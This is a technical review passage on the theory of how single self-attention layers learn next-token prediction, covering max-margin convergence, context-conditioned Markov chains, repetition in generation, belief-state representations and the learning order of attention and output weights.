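Soft composition extends to pairs of tokens that never occurred together. Suppose A and B share contexts in which A comes next three times out of four, B and D share contexts in which B comes next three times out of four, and the query token is the same throughout. A, B and D then form one component, in which A's score exceeds B's by ln 3 and B's exceeds D's by ln 3. A's score therefore exceeds D's by 2 ln 3, so the layer gives A nine times the weight of D in a context containing both. This ratio follows from the model having one score per token and query, and real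 text may not match it.

Some predictions have no basis in the training data. With orthonormal embeddings and a start at W = 0, a token X that never appeared with the query C keeps a score of 0. In the example, the scores of A and B grow as R/3 and the score of C falls as −2R/3, so X ranks below A and B but above C. Given the context (X, C), the layer would therefore put more and more of its attention on X as R grows. If the query token never ended a training context, all the scores stay at 0 and the layer takes a plain average.

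Tokens can tie even when the text is predictable. Suppose A always follows (A, B, C), while B always follows (A, B, D, C). The presence of D determines the next token, but the layer has only one A-B gap for the query C, so the graph ties A and B, and W_fin gives them half the weight each. The loss on each example stays at ln 2, about 0.69, however long training lasts. Soft composition thus covers both real randomness and regularities that depend on combinations of tokens.

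### Experiments under the theorem's assumptions

Li and colleagues tested the theorem on random data. They drew embeddings for six tokens at random from the unit sphere in 8 dimensions, generated six contexts of four tokens each, and picked each context's next token at random from that context. After 4,000 steps, the correlation between W and W_svm, averaged over 100 such data sets, was about 0.987. The part of W in the cyclic subspace ended less than 0.01 from W_fin.

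They also tried acyclic data, in which no tokens tie. They generated it by always choosing the highest-priority token in the context as the next one. With 8 tokens in 8 dimensions and four contexts of six tokens each, the average correlation exceeded 0.99 after 4,000 steps.

The finite part may explain some of the difference between the two results. W_fin is perpendicular to W_svm, so it keeps the correlation below 1 until R is large. In the A-B-C example, the correlation is 0.987 when R is about 5.8, and attention is already very sharp by then.

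The theorem covers ordinary gradient descent, but these runs used normalised gradient descent with steps of length 0.01. The agreement is good evidence that the formula is right for data of this kind. However, each data set had at most six contexts, so the runs only check the mathematics and are too small to model language.

### Why other losses and heads can lead elsewhere

The theorem relies on the convexity of the loss, which depends on the head and the loss function together. Let γ_t be the number that the head returns for the correct next token when attention is entirely on context token t. If these numbers are not negative, the log loss on one example is

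log Σ_t exp(score_t) − log Σ_t γ_t exp(score_t)

With the tied head, the second logarithm reduces to the correct token's score plus a constant, so the loss stays convex. If the head also gives partial credit to other tokens, the second logarithm contains several different scores, and the loss becomes a difference of two convex functions, which may not be convex.

Changing the loss can also remove it. With two tokens and weight p on the correct one, the squared loss (1 − p)² has a slope of −2p(1 − p)² with respect to the score gap. At p = 0.001 that is about −0.002, compared with −0.999 for the log loss. A layer that puts nearly all its weight on the wrong token therefore gets almost no correction from the squared loss.

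Li and colleagues ran experiments with a more general head, requiring only that each token's row of the head respond most strongly to that token's own embedding. They used 8 tokens in 8 dimensions and four contexts of six tokens. W aligned poorly with the W_svm from the data under both squared loss and cross-entropy. To describe the direction W took, they built a second set of graphs, drawing the edges from the tokens that the trained layer had selected. W's correlation with the solution for these graphs exceeded 0.99.

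The layer selected a single token per context with squared loss, which Li and colleagues attribute to a preference for tokens that are most often the right answer. With cross-entropy, it sometimes kept several tokens. The mixing part then ended an average of about 0.09 from the value predicted from the second set of graphs, compared with 9.59 from the value predicted from the original graphs.

The second set of graphs can only be drawn after training, so it explains the form of the solution but can't predict which tokens the layer will select. The squared-loss run changed both the head and the loss, so it doesn't show that squared loss alone causes the trouble. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) provides some evidence that it needn't, using a task in which a model must find a match in its context and copy from it. Even though finite solutions can exist, a minimal attention model trained with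 squared loss still approached a max-margin direction in a range of settings, and its attention concentrated on the true match. The paper proves this for one setting under explicit technical assumptions, with the norm of the query-key matrix growing as the logarithm of the number of steps.

Li and colleagues also have a result for other losses, but it concerns the regularisation path, not gradient descent. If the loss always falls as the correct token's share rises, and its slope is bounded, the path approaches W_svm in direction. With acyclic data, this also holds for the more general head if the max-margin problem has a solution. So the graphs still describe the best direction under these conditions, but gradient descent fails to reach it in the experiments.

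### Training the other weights

The fixed values and head matter especially for soft composition. In the simplified layer, the only way to predict A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25 is to divide attention between them in those proportions. A full layer can make the same prediction without mixing A and B, by attending only to C and storing the preference for A over B in C's value vector and the head.

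Training may favour solutions of this second kind. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) analyses gradient flow when the values and attention scores train together, and finds that attention concentrates on few positions even when more evenly spread attention could represent the same predictor. If the same happens in next-token prediction on text, the finite part of Li and colleagues' formula could be largely due to the identity value matrix. Hard selection would still occur, but the layer might no longer predict the token it selects.

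Results with a trained feed-forward layer also support the claim that the attention layer selects tokens. Huang (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Training Transformers for Next-token Prediction*, describes the training data by partial orders, rankings that may leave some pairs unranked. The training algorithm fits the feed-forward layer first and then the attention layer, and each converges in direction to its own max-margin solution. This analysis does not assume a fixed output stage, but it trains the two layers one after the other, whereas real models train them together.

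### Next tokens that are missing from the context

When the next token is missing from the context, the copying head gives it a probability of zero, so the log loss is infinite for every W. Li and colleagues point out that such examples do not affect the training of W, so the theorem applies to the examples that remain once they are removed.

The remaining sample over-represents words that recur, such as "the", and names that a document mentions repeatedly. It never includes a word's first appearance in a document.

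With a more flexible head, missing tokens could still be useful. Attention would select the context token that gives the best prediction when passed through the head, and a max-margin problem would separate that token from the rest. This is close to the setting of Wu and colleagues, where attention must select the token whose partner comes next. The edges of the graph would then start from the most useful token instead of the next token. One could no longer draw the graph from the text alone, because usefulness depends on the head.

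### More tokens than dimensions

The tied head requires at least one embedding dimension per token. Real models have fewer, so some orderings may be impossible. For example, if B's embedding is the midpoint between those of A and D, B's score is always halfway between theirs, and no W can rank B first.

Li and colleagues studied this using a vocabulary of 512 tokens and 16 contexts of 128 tokens, varying the dimension from 2 to 512. In low dimensions, no W could satisfy all the constraints. They interpret the outcome as a relaxed version of Graph-SVM, in which the layer separates the tokens correctly for as much of the data as it can. The full problem became solvable as the dimension grew.

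They still argue that the dimension requirement isn't necessary in practice, and trained with 10,000 tokens in only 128 dimensions. They bypassed the tied head and kept its effect by adding up each token's attention weight directly. Over 100 data sets, the correlation with W_svm again averaged about 0.987, and the error in the mixing part fell to 0.025.

The data in this run were sparse, however. Each data set had 16 contexts of 64 tokens, so the layer had to rank the correct token above at most 63 others in each context, and 128 dimensions are ample for that. For a common query token in real text, it would have to rank thousands of tokens at once. If the tokens were drawn uniformly, two of the 16 contexts would share a query token in only about 1% of the data sets, and a graph that comes from a single context has no ties because all its edges start from one token. The experiment is therefore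 a reasonable test of hard retrieval with a large vocabulary, but hardly a test of soft composition.

### Word order

Without positions, the layer treats (A, B, C) and (B, A, C) as the same context. If the rule in the data is to repeat the token two places back, the first context is followed by A and the second by B. The graph therefore ties A and B, and the layer splits its weight evenly between them, although a layer with access to positions could predict the right token every time. Some ties in the graph thus come from leaving out word order and would disappear in a model that included it.

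Adding positions can make the loss nonconvex even with the tied head, so the theorem doesn't directly extend to this case. Two copies of the correct token at different positions can have different scores, so the second logarithm in the loss no longer reduces to a single score.

### How often would real text give a strict priority?

In Li and colleagues' experiments, strict priorities vanished as the number of random contexts grew. With everything else fixed, new edges closed more cycles, and the components merged until only one remained. W_svm is then zero, so there is no hard retrieval. But each next token was picked at random from its context, so for any two tokens, each eventually came next in a context that contained the other. Real text is more orderly, and these experiments don't measure how many strict priorities it contains.

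In a story about a dog and a cat, "the" comes before "dog" in some places and before "cat" in others, and after the first page nearly every context contains both words. The graph for "the" soon has edges in both directions between "dog" and "cat", so they tie. Words that can follow the same query token will often tie in this way. But "of" almost never follows "the", and a token that never follows the query token has no outgoing edges in that query token's graph, so it can't tie with any other token.

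With enough text, each graph should come close to having two levels, with a large component of tokens that have followed the query token on top and the tokens that never have below it. Hard retrieval would then amount to a bigram filter that keeps only the words in the context that can follow the last word. Most of the choice among those plausible words would happen in soft composition.

Adding data can weaken a priority but can't reverse it. In *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2025) consider a layer trained on two merged data sets, each representing a topic. They prove that tokens tied in either set stay tied after the merger, and that a strict priority either survives or becomes a tie. This is because merging only adds edges.

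This result covers retrieval but not soft composition, since Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez use only the limiting direction of W, scaled to norm 1. Including W_fin can reverse which token the layer weights more heavily. If A follows (A, B, C) three times in one data set and B follows it nine times in the other, the merged graph ties them and the layer gives B a weight of 0.75.

The scaling also affects their conclusion that the layer can leave the topic of its input only if a lower-priority token occurs more often than all the higher-priority ones. At norm 1, A's score in the A-B-C example exceeds C's by only 1.22, so four copies of C outweigh a single A. At R = 10, with the finite part included, it would take about 38,000 copies. Such a topic change is therefore possible if the layer's weights have stayed small, but practically impossible after long training.

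A single unusual sentence can also turn a strict priority into a tie. For example, if someone writing about grammar mentions "the 'of' in this phrase" and the tokeniser drops the quotation marks, "of" has now followed "the". Under the theorem, the gap then stops growing instead of growing forever, but this makes very little difference in practice. If A comes next a million times and B once, in contexts that contain both, the A-B gap stops at ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, and B keeps a millionth of the weight. Without the stray example the gap would have no limit, but in the two-token case it would take a training time of about 500,000 to reach 13.8. For most of that time, the attention weights would be almost the same with or without the stray example.

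## Is the trained layer an automaton?

Li and colleagues use "automaton" loosely for hard retrieval followed by soft composition, without specifying states or transitions. In computer science, a finite automaton has a fixed, finite set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current one and the next input symbol. For example, a two-state automaton can track whether the text so far contains an even or odd number of As. Each A switches the state and every other letter leaves it unchanged, so the machine needs no more memory for a long text than for a short one.

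### What the prediction depends on

Without positional information, the simplified layer's prediction depends on the last token and on how often each token has occurred. A machine could update both one token at a time, by replacing the last token and adding 1 to a count. With a vocabulary of three tokens, this machine needs 165 states to represent all 59,049 contexts of length 10. But the counts have no upper limit, so the number of states grows with the length of the text, and no finite automaton can match the layer on texts of every length.

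The layer does become a finite automaton in the limit of hard retrieval, provided the training data strictly rank all the tokens for every query token. As W grows, the weight on the highest-ranked token in a context approaches 1, however many copies of the other tokens the context contains. The limiting prediction then depends only on the last token and on which tokens have occurred. A vocabulary of K tokens gives K × 2^(K−1) states, or 12 for three tokens. Li and colleagues' term "automaton" fits this case best. If some tokens tie, the layer mixes them in proportions that depend on their counts, and the number of states is again unlimited.

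Even the finite version is a restricted automaton. The set of tokens that have occurred can only grow, so it can never return to an earlier set. The layer also cannot implement the even-odd automaton, whatever the size of W. With the last token and the other counts fixed, each extra A raises A's share of the attention, but the even-odd rule would need that share to alternately rise and fall.

### The context-conditioned Markov chain

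Ildiz and colleagues give an exact description of the simplified layer at any finite W. It starts from a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Here the states are tokens, and π_ij is the probability that token j follows token i. In a context-conditioned Markov chain, the counts of the tokens in the context reweight these base probabilities:

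P(next token is j) = m_j π_ij / Σ_k m_k π_ik

where i is the last token and m_j is the number of times j occurs in the context.

In the limit, the base probabilities after C in the A-B-C example are 0.75 for A, 0.25 for B and 0 for C. The layer weights each base probability by the number of times the token appears in the context. For the context (A, B, B, C), this gives 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B, which normalize to 0.6 and 0.4. An ordinary Markov chain with the same base probabilities would give 0.75 and 0.25 after every C, so the last token alone is not a sufficient state for the layer.

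The formula follows from the softmax. For each query token, the base probabilities are the softmax of the attention scores with every vocabulary token counted once. In a real context, each copy of a token contributes its own exponential, so the token's weight before normalization is multiplied by its count.

Conversely, Ildiz and colleagues prove that, with the fixed copying head, every base chain without zero probabilities corresponds to exactly one W, ignoring the parts of W that cannot affect the output. This leaves K(K − 1) free numbers, since the K probabilities after each token must sum to 1.

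Giving C zero probability, as in the example, would require an infinite score gap, which connects this result to the theorem on hard retrieval. If a layer with finite weights generates the training data, every token in a context has a nonzero probability of coming next. With enough samples, all tokens that share a context tie in the token-priority graph, and W converges to a finite matrix. Ildiz and colleagues' theory of learning therefore covers only soft composition, and hard retrieval is the limit in which some base probabilities fall to zero.

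When the input includes position vectors, each occurrence of a token adds a position-dependent amount to that token's count, instead of adding 1. Ildiz and colleagues show this for contexts of a fixed length and a head that ignores the position vectors.

*Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (Choi, Wang and Huang, 2026) analyses embeddings with fewer dimensions than tokens, which the copying head rules out. But its model has no attention and predicts from the last token alone, so it learns an ordinary Markov chain.

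### Recovering the weights from samples

Suppose a researcher can prompt a layer and sample its next tokens, but cannot read its weights. Ildiz and colleagues ask when a second layer trained on these samples would end up with the same W. They compare the task to training a small model on a large model's answers.

If the base chain has no zero probabilities, unlimited samples recover W if and only if every query token's co-occurrence graph is connected, meaning that a path links every pair of tokens. The nodes of this graph are the vocabulary tokens, and an edge joins two tokens if some prompt ending in that query token contains both. Unlike in the token-priority graph, the edges have no direction and don't depend on which token came next.

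Each prompt gives only the ratios between the base probabilities of its own tokens. As in soft composition, these ratios multiply along a chain of prompts that share tokens. If no such chain links two tokens, the ratio between their base probabilities could have any value.

In self-attention, every prompt contains its own query token, which links all the other tokens in the prompt. The condition therefore reduces to requiring that every token appear in at least one prompt ending in each query token. With the 37,000-token vocabulary of the original English–German transformer, the prompts would have to cover about 1.4 billion pairs. When the condition holds, the loss has a single minimum over the relevant part of W, and gradient descent from zero converges to the true weights.

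The graph condition assumes unlimited samples. For n independent samples, where n is at least a constant times K², Ildiz and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ

‖W_estimated − W_true‖_F² ≤ constant × K² log(n/(Kδ)) / n

Apart from the logarithm, halving the distance to the true W takes four times as many samples. The same rate bounds how far the loss is above its minimum.

The constant depends on the true W and on the prompts, and it includes some of the effect of vocabulary size, so K²/n doesn't show the full effect. For the loss, K²/n matches the standard statistical rule that the excess loss is about half the number of free parameters divided by n. The error in W grows faster with K. With perpendicular embeddings of length 1, the usual large-sample formula gives an expected squared error of more than K²(K − 1)²/n. For ten tokens this is 8,100/n, while K²/n is 100/n.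 The published rate is therefore a good guide to how the error in W falls with more data, but not to how much more data a larger vocabulary needs.

### Why generation collapses into repetition

When the layer generates text, each token it produces joins the context and raises that token's count, which makes the token more likely to appear again. Ildiz and colleagues simulated this with a random layer and a vocabulary of six tokens. Within 500 generated tokens, a single token dominated the output almost completely. When they changed the base chain so that no token could follow itself, two tokens dominated instead.

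The mathematical result concerns two tokens, one strong and one weak. Whichever token came last, the strong token has a base probability of 1 − p and the weak token has a base probability of p, which is below 0.5. Suppose p is 0.25 and the context contains nine copies of the strong token and one of the weak. The weak token makes up 10% of the context, but its chance of coming next is only 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 9), or 3.6%, so its share tends to fall further.

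According to the lemma, the weak token's expected share is below t^(−q) once the number of generated tokens t is large enough, where

q = 1 − p/(1 − p)

For p = 0.25, q is 2/3 and the bound is 1% at t = 1,000.

| Base probability p of the weak token | q | t^(−q) at t = 1,000 | t^(−q) at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.2% | 0.0005% |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.40 | 0.33 | 10% | 1% |
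| 0.45 | 0.18 | 28% | 8% |

The published proof approximates several quantities, but an older model, the Pólya urn, supports the exponent. In a Pólya urn, someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The two-token process is an urn in which balls of one colour are easier to draw. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (2024) studies a broad class of urns, including those with such unequal drawing weights.

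The exponent follows from a model in which each copy of the strong token produces new copies at rate 1 − p and each copy of the weak token at rate p. The chance that the next new copy is weak is then exactly the layer's probability for the weak token. After time s, the strong count is proportional to e^((1−p)s) and the weak count to e^(ps), so the weak count grows as the strong count to the power p/(1 − p). Dividing the weak count by the length of the text, t, gives a share proportional to t^(−q).

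The factor in front of t^(−q) is random and depends on the prompt, so the lemma's bound is not exactly right as stated. For p = 0.25 and a prompt with one copy of each token, the weak token's expected share in a long text is about 1.35 times t^(−q). If the prompt contains ten copies of the weak token and one of the strong, the factor is about 13.5. The rate of collapse is correct, but the figure of 1% at t = 1,000 is only a rough guide.

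Ildiz and colleagues prove that every token, including the weak one, recurs infinitely often if all base probabilities are positive and the prompt contains every token. Each token's chance of coming next at step t is at least a constant divided by t, and these chances sum to infinity over all steps. For p = 0.25, the weak token's count grows as the cube root of t.

At p = 0.5, neither token has an advantage and the process is an ordinary Pólya urn. Each token's share settles at a random level, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 if the prompt contains one copy of each token.

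The lemma doesn't cover tokens whose base probabilities depend on the last token. If each of two tokens has a base probability of 0.75 of being followed by the other, the rarer token's share tends to grow, and both shares approach one half. For larger vocabularies, the evidence for collapse comes from simulations.

In the limit of hard retrieval, however, repetition is certain. With a strict ranking for every query token, the last token and the set of available tokens determine the next token. Generation can't add to that set, because the layer only copies from its context. The text must therefore enter a loop in which each token appears once, so the loop is no longer than the number of different tokens in the prompt.

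### The change at p = 1/3

Ildiz and colleagues also ask whether one endless generated text would be enough to recover W. Every transition would have to recur infinitely often, including the weak token followed by itself. The weak token's share at step t is roughly t^(−q), so the chance that two successive tokens are both weak is roughly t^(−2q). If q is above 1/2, which means that p is below 1/3, the sum of these chances over all t is finite. The weak token would then follow itself only a finite number of times, so we could not determine the probability of that transition even from an endless text.

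In their simulations, the number of these transitions grew faster than the logarithm of t when p was above 1/3, and more slowly when p was below 1/3. But they call the argument non-rigorous, because it treats the expected share as the actual share in every run.

The urn supplies the missing step for this two-token process. In almost every run, the actual share is close to a positive random constant times t^(−q) for large t. The change at 1/3 then follows from a conditional version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, which relates the sum of events' probabilities to whether infinitely many of them occur. At p = 1/3 itself, the chances fall as 1/t and their sum is infinite, so the weak token follows itself infinitely often. Ildiz and colleagues incorrectly group this case with the smaller values.

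### What the GPT-2 example shows

Ildiz and colleagues connect their result to real language models with a single answer from GPT-2, a many-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. When asked what a large language model is, GPT-2 started to answer, then kept repeating one sentence. It ended with the words "represent the language in a way that is consistent with the rules".

The example shows that a trained transformer can fall into a loop. It doesn't show that growing token counts caused the loop, and one prompt isn't enough to estimate how often loops occur.

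The repetition also takes a different form from the one the theory predicts. In the repeated sentence, "the" comes before "language" in one place and before "rules" in another. Once the token frequencies have settled, the context-conditioned chain gives almost the same probabilities after every "the", so it would sample one of the two words at random and soon break the pattern. To reproduce the sentence, a model needs information about earlier words and their order.

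Other explanations of repetition don't involve growing counts. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020) begins with an ordinary Markov model, whose probabilities stay fixed as the text grows. According to Ildiz and colleagues, the paper attributes repetition to words that too many other words lead to. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, prove that under certain statistical assumptions, generation by a multi-layer transformer also approaches an ordinary Markov chain as the context grows. A chain that depends only on the current token would have the same trouble with the two uses of "the".

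### Data from a hidden-state source

In the work so far, the layer itself was the candidate automaton. The data could instead come from an automaton with random transitions, whose state the layer has to infer. A hidden Markov model, for example, moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step, and an observer sees only the tokens.

The best predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates these probabilities, together called the belief state, after every token using Bayes' rule. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) reports that transformers trained on such data represent belief states linearly in their internal vectors. Each update depends on the previous belief state, whereas an attention layer processes all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*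 (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a single layer handles this difference.

The source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, here called A, B and C. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability x and stays where it is with probability 1 − 2x. It then emits the new state's own token with probability α and each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2.

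Suppose x = 0.15, α = 0.6, and A is the token of state 1. All three states are equally likely at the start, so the belief in state 1 is 0.60 after one A. The source may move before the next token, which lowers the belief to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48. If the next token is also A, the belief rises by Bayes' rule to (0.48 × 0.6) / (0.48 × 0.6 + 0.52 × 0.2) ≈ 0.73, where 0.52 is the probability of the other two states together.

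### How one layer replaces the sequence of updates with a sum

An attention layer can add up contributions from separate tokens, but it can't feed the result of one update into the next. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore propose that it computes

P(state now) + Σ_s [P(state now given token s) − P(state now)]

The first term is the probability without any context, and each term in the sum is the correction for one token, calculated as if no other token were known. For Mess3, the correction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x with each step back, because older tokens carry less information about the current state.

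In the example, the factor is 0.55. The latest A raises the probability of state 1 by 0.27, and the A before it raises it by 0.15. Adding these to 0.33 gives 0.75, close to the exact value of 0.73.

| Tokens so far | Exact belief in state 1 | Parallel sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, A | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| A, A, A | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| A, B | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| A long run of As | 0.82 | 0.93 |

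The sum overshoots during long runs because it counts each A as separate evidence, although after several As another one is hardly surprising. With more informative tokens, the sum can exceed 1 and so no longer be a probability. For α = 0.9 and the same x, a long run of As would give 1.59.

A machine could also compute this sum one token at a time, by multiplying the previous total correction by 1 − 3x and adding the new token's correction. Its state would be two numbers, since the corrections to the three probabilities always add up to zero. These numbers can take infinitely many values as the text grows, so this machine is not a finite automaton either. But a token's effect on its state shrinks over time, whereas in the simplified layer without positions a token counts equally no matter how long ago it occurred.

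### What the trained layers contain

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer transformer for each pair of α and x. The models had a width of 64, one or two attention heads, learned positions, trainable value matrices, a residual connection and a feed-forward layer. They trained each model on about 15 million tokens, then recorded its internal vectors for every possible sequence of up to 10 tokens.

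The attention weights fell by a factor of about 1 − 3x with each step of distance and hardly depended on which tokens were there. The value vectors contained the information about the tokens, forming three clusters, one for each token, that pointed to the corners of a triangle. This is nearly the reverse of the simplified layer, where the values are fixed and the attention weights depend entirely on the tokens.

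Attention weights must sum to 1, but the factors in the parallel sum don't have to. The trained layers compensated for this difference at the first position, which received more attention than later positions at the same distance but had a shorter value vector. Piotrowski and colleagues' equations predict this trade-off.

The embeddings at the first two positions pointed opposite to the predicted direction, and the researchers don't know why. The parallel sum closely matched the vectors after attention for α between 0.2 and 0.6, but the deviations grew outside this range.

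Beliefs also account for only part of the variation in the vectors. The possible beliefs form a flat triangle, so a linear copy of them would lie in a plane. For x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the best-fitting plane captured 89% of the variation after attention and 77% at the final output, so at least 23% of the final variation must come from something else.

Sources that switch states often provide the clearest test. When x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections alternate in sign. At x = 0.5, for example, the source never stays in the same state, and an A one step back is evidence against state 1 now. A single head can't produce this pattern because attention weights are never negative. As predicted, one-head models performed worse and represented the beliefs incompletely. Two-head models learned value vectors pointing in opposite directions, with one head handling odd distances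 and the other even distances. Their representations matched the theory.

The feed-forward layer completes the calculation by adjusting the attention output to approximately match the exact beliefs. For a long run of As, for example, it moves 0.93 back towards 0.82. It can make this correction only if attention produces different outputs for contexts that call for different beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues observed that distinct regions stayed well separated for Mess3, but they leave the mathematical form of the correction open.

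## In what order does the layer learn when its other weights are trained too?

Li and colleagues train only the query-key matrix, so the layer can lower the loss only by moving attention. Their copying head predicts the right token as soon as attention reaches the right position, so attention gets a useful error signal from the first step. In a real layer, the output weights (the value matrix and the prediction head) start near zero or at random and are trained along with the query-key matrix.

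Take a context of two tokens, a and b, where the next token is x. Suppose the output weights give x a logit lead of g over its only rival if attention is entirely on a, and no lead if it is entirely on b. With half the attention on each, the slope of the loss with respect to a's attention score has the size

(g/4) / (1 + e^(g/2))

This is 0 at g = 0, 0.09 at g = 1, 0.14 at g = 2.5 and 0.02 at g = 10. The attention score can't change until the output weights begin to distinguish a from b, and it barely changes once they make the prediction nearly certain. The output weights can change from the start, because the slope with respect to g is already −0.25 at g = 0. Freezing the output weights at useful values hides both the initial delay in attention's learning and the later slowdown.

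### Scanning and snapping

*Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a layer with two trainable tables. One holds an attention score for each pair of query token and context token. The other holds the output weights, which set how much each context token raises the logit of each possible next token. Both tables start at zero, so attention is uniform at first. The layer rescales the attention output to length 1 and can't attend to the query token itself.

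The training data come in classes, one for each next token n. Each class has a fixed query token and a probability P(l|n) that token l fills any given place in the context. Several classes can share a query token. For example, suppose the query token "the" comes before both "dog" and "cat". Contexts for "dog" are on average 40% "house", 40% "bark" and 20% "leash", and contexts for "cat" are 40% "house", 40% "purr" and 20% "litter". "House" is a common token, because it occurs with more than one next token. The other four are distinct tokens, because each occurs with only one.

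The analysis rests on three main assumptions:

1. The layer has no positional encoding.
2. Contexts are so long that each token's share of the context equals P(l|n).
3. The output weights learn much faster than the attention scores.

The proofs also require the attention outputs of different classes to be nearly perpendicular, and they use a slightly modified update for the output weights.

If z_l is the attention score of token l under the query token, its attention weight in class n is

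c_nl = P(l|n) exp(z_l) / Σ_k P(k|n) exp(z_k)

This is the formula of the context-conditioned Markov chain, with frequencies in place of counts. Let f_n be the vector of these weights rescaled to length 1. The score of a distinct token then grows at the rate

dz_l/dt = η_Z ξ_n(t) f_nl²

where η_Z is the learning rate of the attention scores. The factor ξ_n(t) is always positive and depends on how much error remains and how much the classes overlap. For a common token, each pair of classes n and n′ contributes a term proportional to

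f_nl (s f_nl − f_n′l)

where s is the dot product of f_n and f_n′. If the token is equally frequent in both classes, this is negative, because s is below 1.

In the example, s is 0.44. Up to a shared factor, the score of "house" initially falls at a rate of 0.49, the scores of "bark" and "purr" rise at 0.20, and the scores of "leash" and "litter" rise at 0.05. "Bark" is twice as frequent as "leash", but its score grows four times as fast. The vocabulary is too small for the theorem to apply, but the equation gives these signs and ratios. Tian and colleagues prove that a common token's score falls when there is only one common token. With several, the decline depends on further conditions.

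The more frequent of two distinct tokens gains attention faster as its lead grows. Let r be the ratio of its attention weight to the other token's. Each time its score rises by 1, r² − 1 is multiplied by e². If "bark" starts with twice the weight of "leash", it has 4.8 times the weight after its score rises by 1, and 12.8 times after its score rises by 2. Attention therefore leaves the distinct tokens in order, starting with the rarest, which is the "scan" in the paper's title.

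If this went on, one token would soon take everything, but the faster output weights use up the error first. The error signal that reaches attention rises at the start, because the output weights are learning to tell the classes apart, and later falls roughly as (log t)/t, because they already predict well. Tian and colleagues put the change at about

t₀ = 2K ln M / η_Y

where K is the number of next tokens, M is the vocabulary size and η_Y is the learning rate of the output weights. For K = 10, M = 1,000 and η_Y = 0.5, this is about 276 steps.

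They estimate that, with one common token and one shared query token, the leading token's score grows only like the logarithm of a logarithm after t₀. With the numbers above, training from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000 adds at most 0.25 to that score. In the two-token example with the fixed copying head, the same thousandfold increase in steps widened the score gap by about 7. In the limit, only the leading token would remain in the mixture, but in practice the mixture is frozen, or "snapped", with several tokens still in it.

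A higher η_Y therefore makes attention freeze earlier and leaves it more spread out. Tian and colleagues tested this on two classes that shared 10 tokens and had 10 distinct tokens each. With equal learning rates, attention ended up concentrated on the most frequent distinct tokens. When η_Y was ten times η_Z, training converged faster but attention was less sparse. On larger synthetic data, raising η_Y had this effect only once it was more than about twice η_Z, as one might expect, since the analysis assumes that the output weights learn much faster. The optimiser also matters, since with Adam the layer focused on different subsets of distinct tokens at different learning rates.

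They also trained one-layer and three-layer transformers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Attention in the first layer became sparse and then stopped changing, although the learning rate stayed constant. This supports the freeze, but we can't tell from sparsity alone whether the tokens that lost attention were the common ones.

A follow-up, *JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), adds a residual connection and a nonlinear feed-forward layer. It shows that, for attention without the softmax's normalisation, each attention score equals half the sum of the squared feed-forward weights on that token, plus a constant. If the feed-forward layer is linear, attention ends up on a single token. If it is nonlinear, the weights on the tokens that occur most often with the query grow first and the others catch up later, so attention narrows and then spreads out again. One-layer models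 trained on WikiText with a small learning rate showed this pattern and had the lowest validation loss, while large learning rates left attention extremely sparse. The pattern was weaker in larger pre-trained models.

### Output weights first, attention second

Huang builds the order into the training algorithm, which yields explicit convergence rates. The data must be perfectly predictable. As in Wu and colleagues' data, each token has a fixed partner, and the next token is always the partner of some context token. In Huang's data, no two tokens share a partner, and the query token determines which context token's partner comes next.

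Huang illustrates this with four sentence patterns made of a subject S, a verb V, an object O and a punctuation mark P: SVOP, VOP, OPP and PSV. The first two tokens of each pattern give the partners, so V is the partner of S, O of V, P of O and S of P. After "SV" comes O, the partner of V, so V ranks above S when V is the query. After "SVO" comes P, the partner of O, so O ranks above both S and V when O is the query. In these rankings, which are the partial orders, the top token is the one whose partner comes next, whereas in Li and colleagues' token-priority graph it is the next token itself.

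Huang also excludes any token that ranks above one token and below another under the same query, so each order has only two levels, plus unranked tokens. This makes the analysis tractable, but it rules out most of the chains of priority that Li and colleagues' graphs allow.

Training has the same two stages as in Wu and colleagues' analysis of Muon, but uses normalised gradient descent. The first stage trains the output weights, and the second trains the query-key matrix W with the output weights frozen. The proofs rely on two of the assumptions in that analysis, that the embeddings are perpendicular and that the correct token occurs at least as often as any wrong one in its context.

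After t steps of the first stage, the cosine between the output weights and their max-margin solution is within a constant times (log t)/t of 1. After t steps of the second stage, the cosine between W and its max-margin solution is within a constant times (log t)²/t of 1, so the distance between their directions is at most on the order of (log t)/√t. The norm of W grows in proportion to t, so the attention on wrong tokens shrinks exponentially. The loss also falls exponentially, down to a floor that depends on how long the first stage lasted.

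The constant in the bound for W is very large. It includes the number of distinct contexts, the fourth power of the maximum sentence length and the fourth power of the norm of the max-margin solution. For the four sentence patterns above and a step size of 1, the bound guarantees nothing about the direction of W during the first 50 million steps. Actual training is much faster. In Huang's experiment with 20 tokens, each stage ran for 900 steps, and both sets of weights approached their predicted directions. The theorem is therefore useful for predicting how the error shrinks, but not how long training takes.

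The trained layer can also handle some new contexts. As in Li and colleagues' layer, a token that has no rank in the data under a query keeps a score of 0, between the scores of the top tokens and the bottom ones. Given "SP", which never occurred in training, the layer attends to S and predicts V. It predicts an object after "VP" by the same rule, although Huang points out that ending the sentence there may be better.

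### Does attention need to wait?

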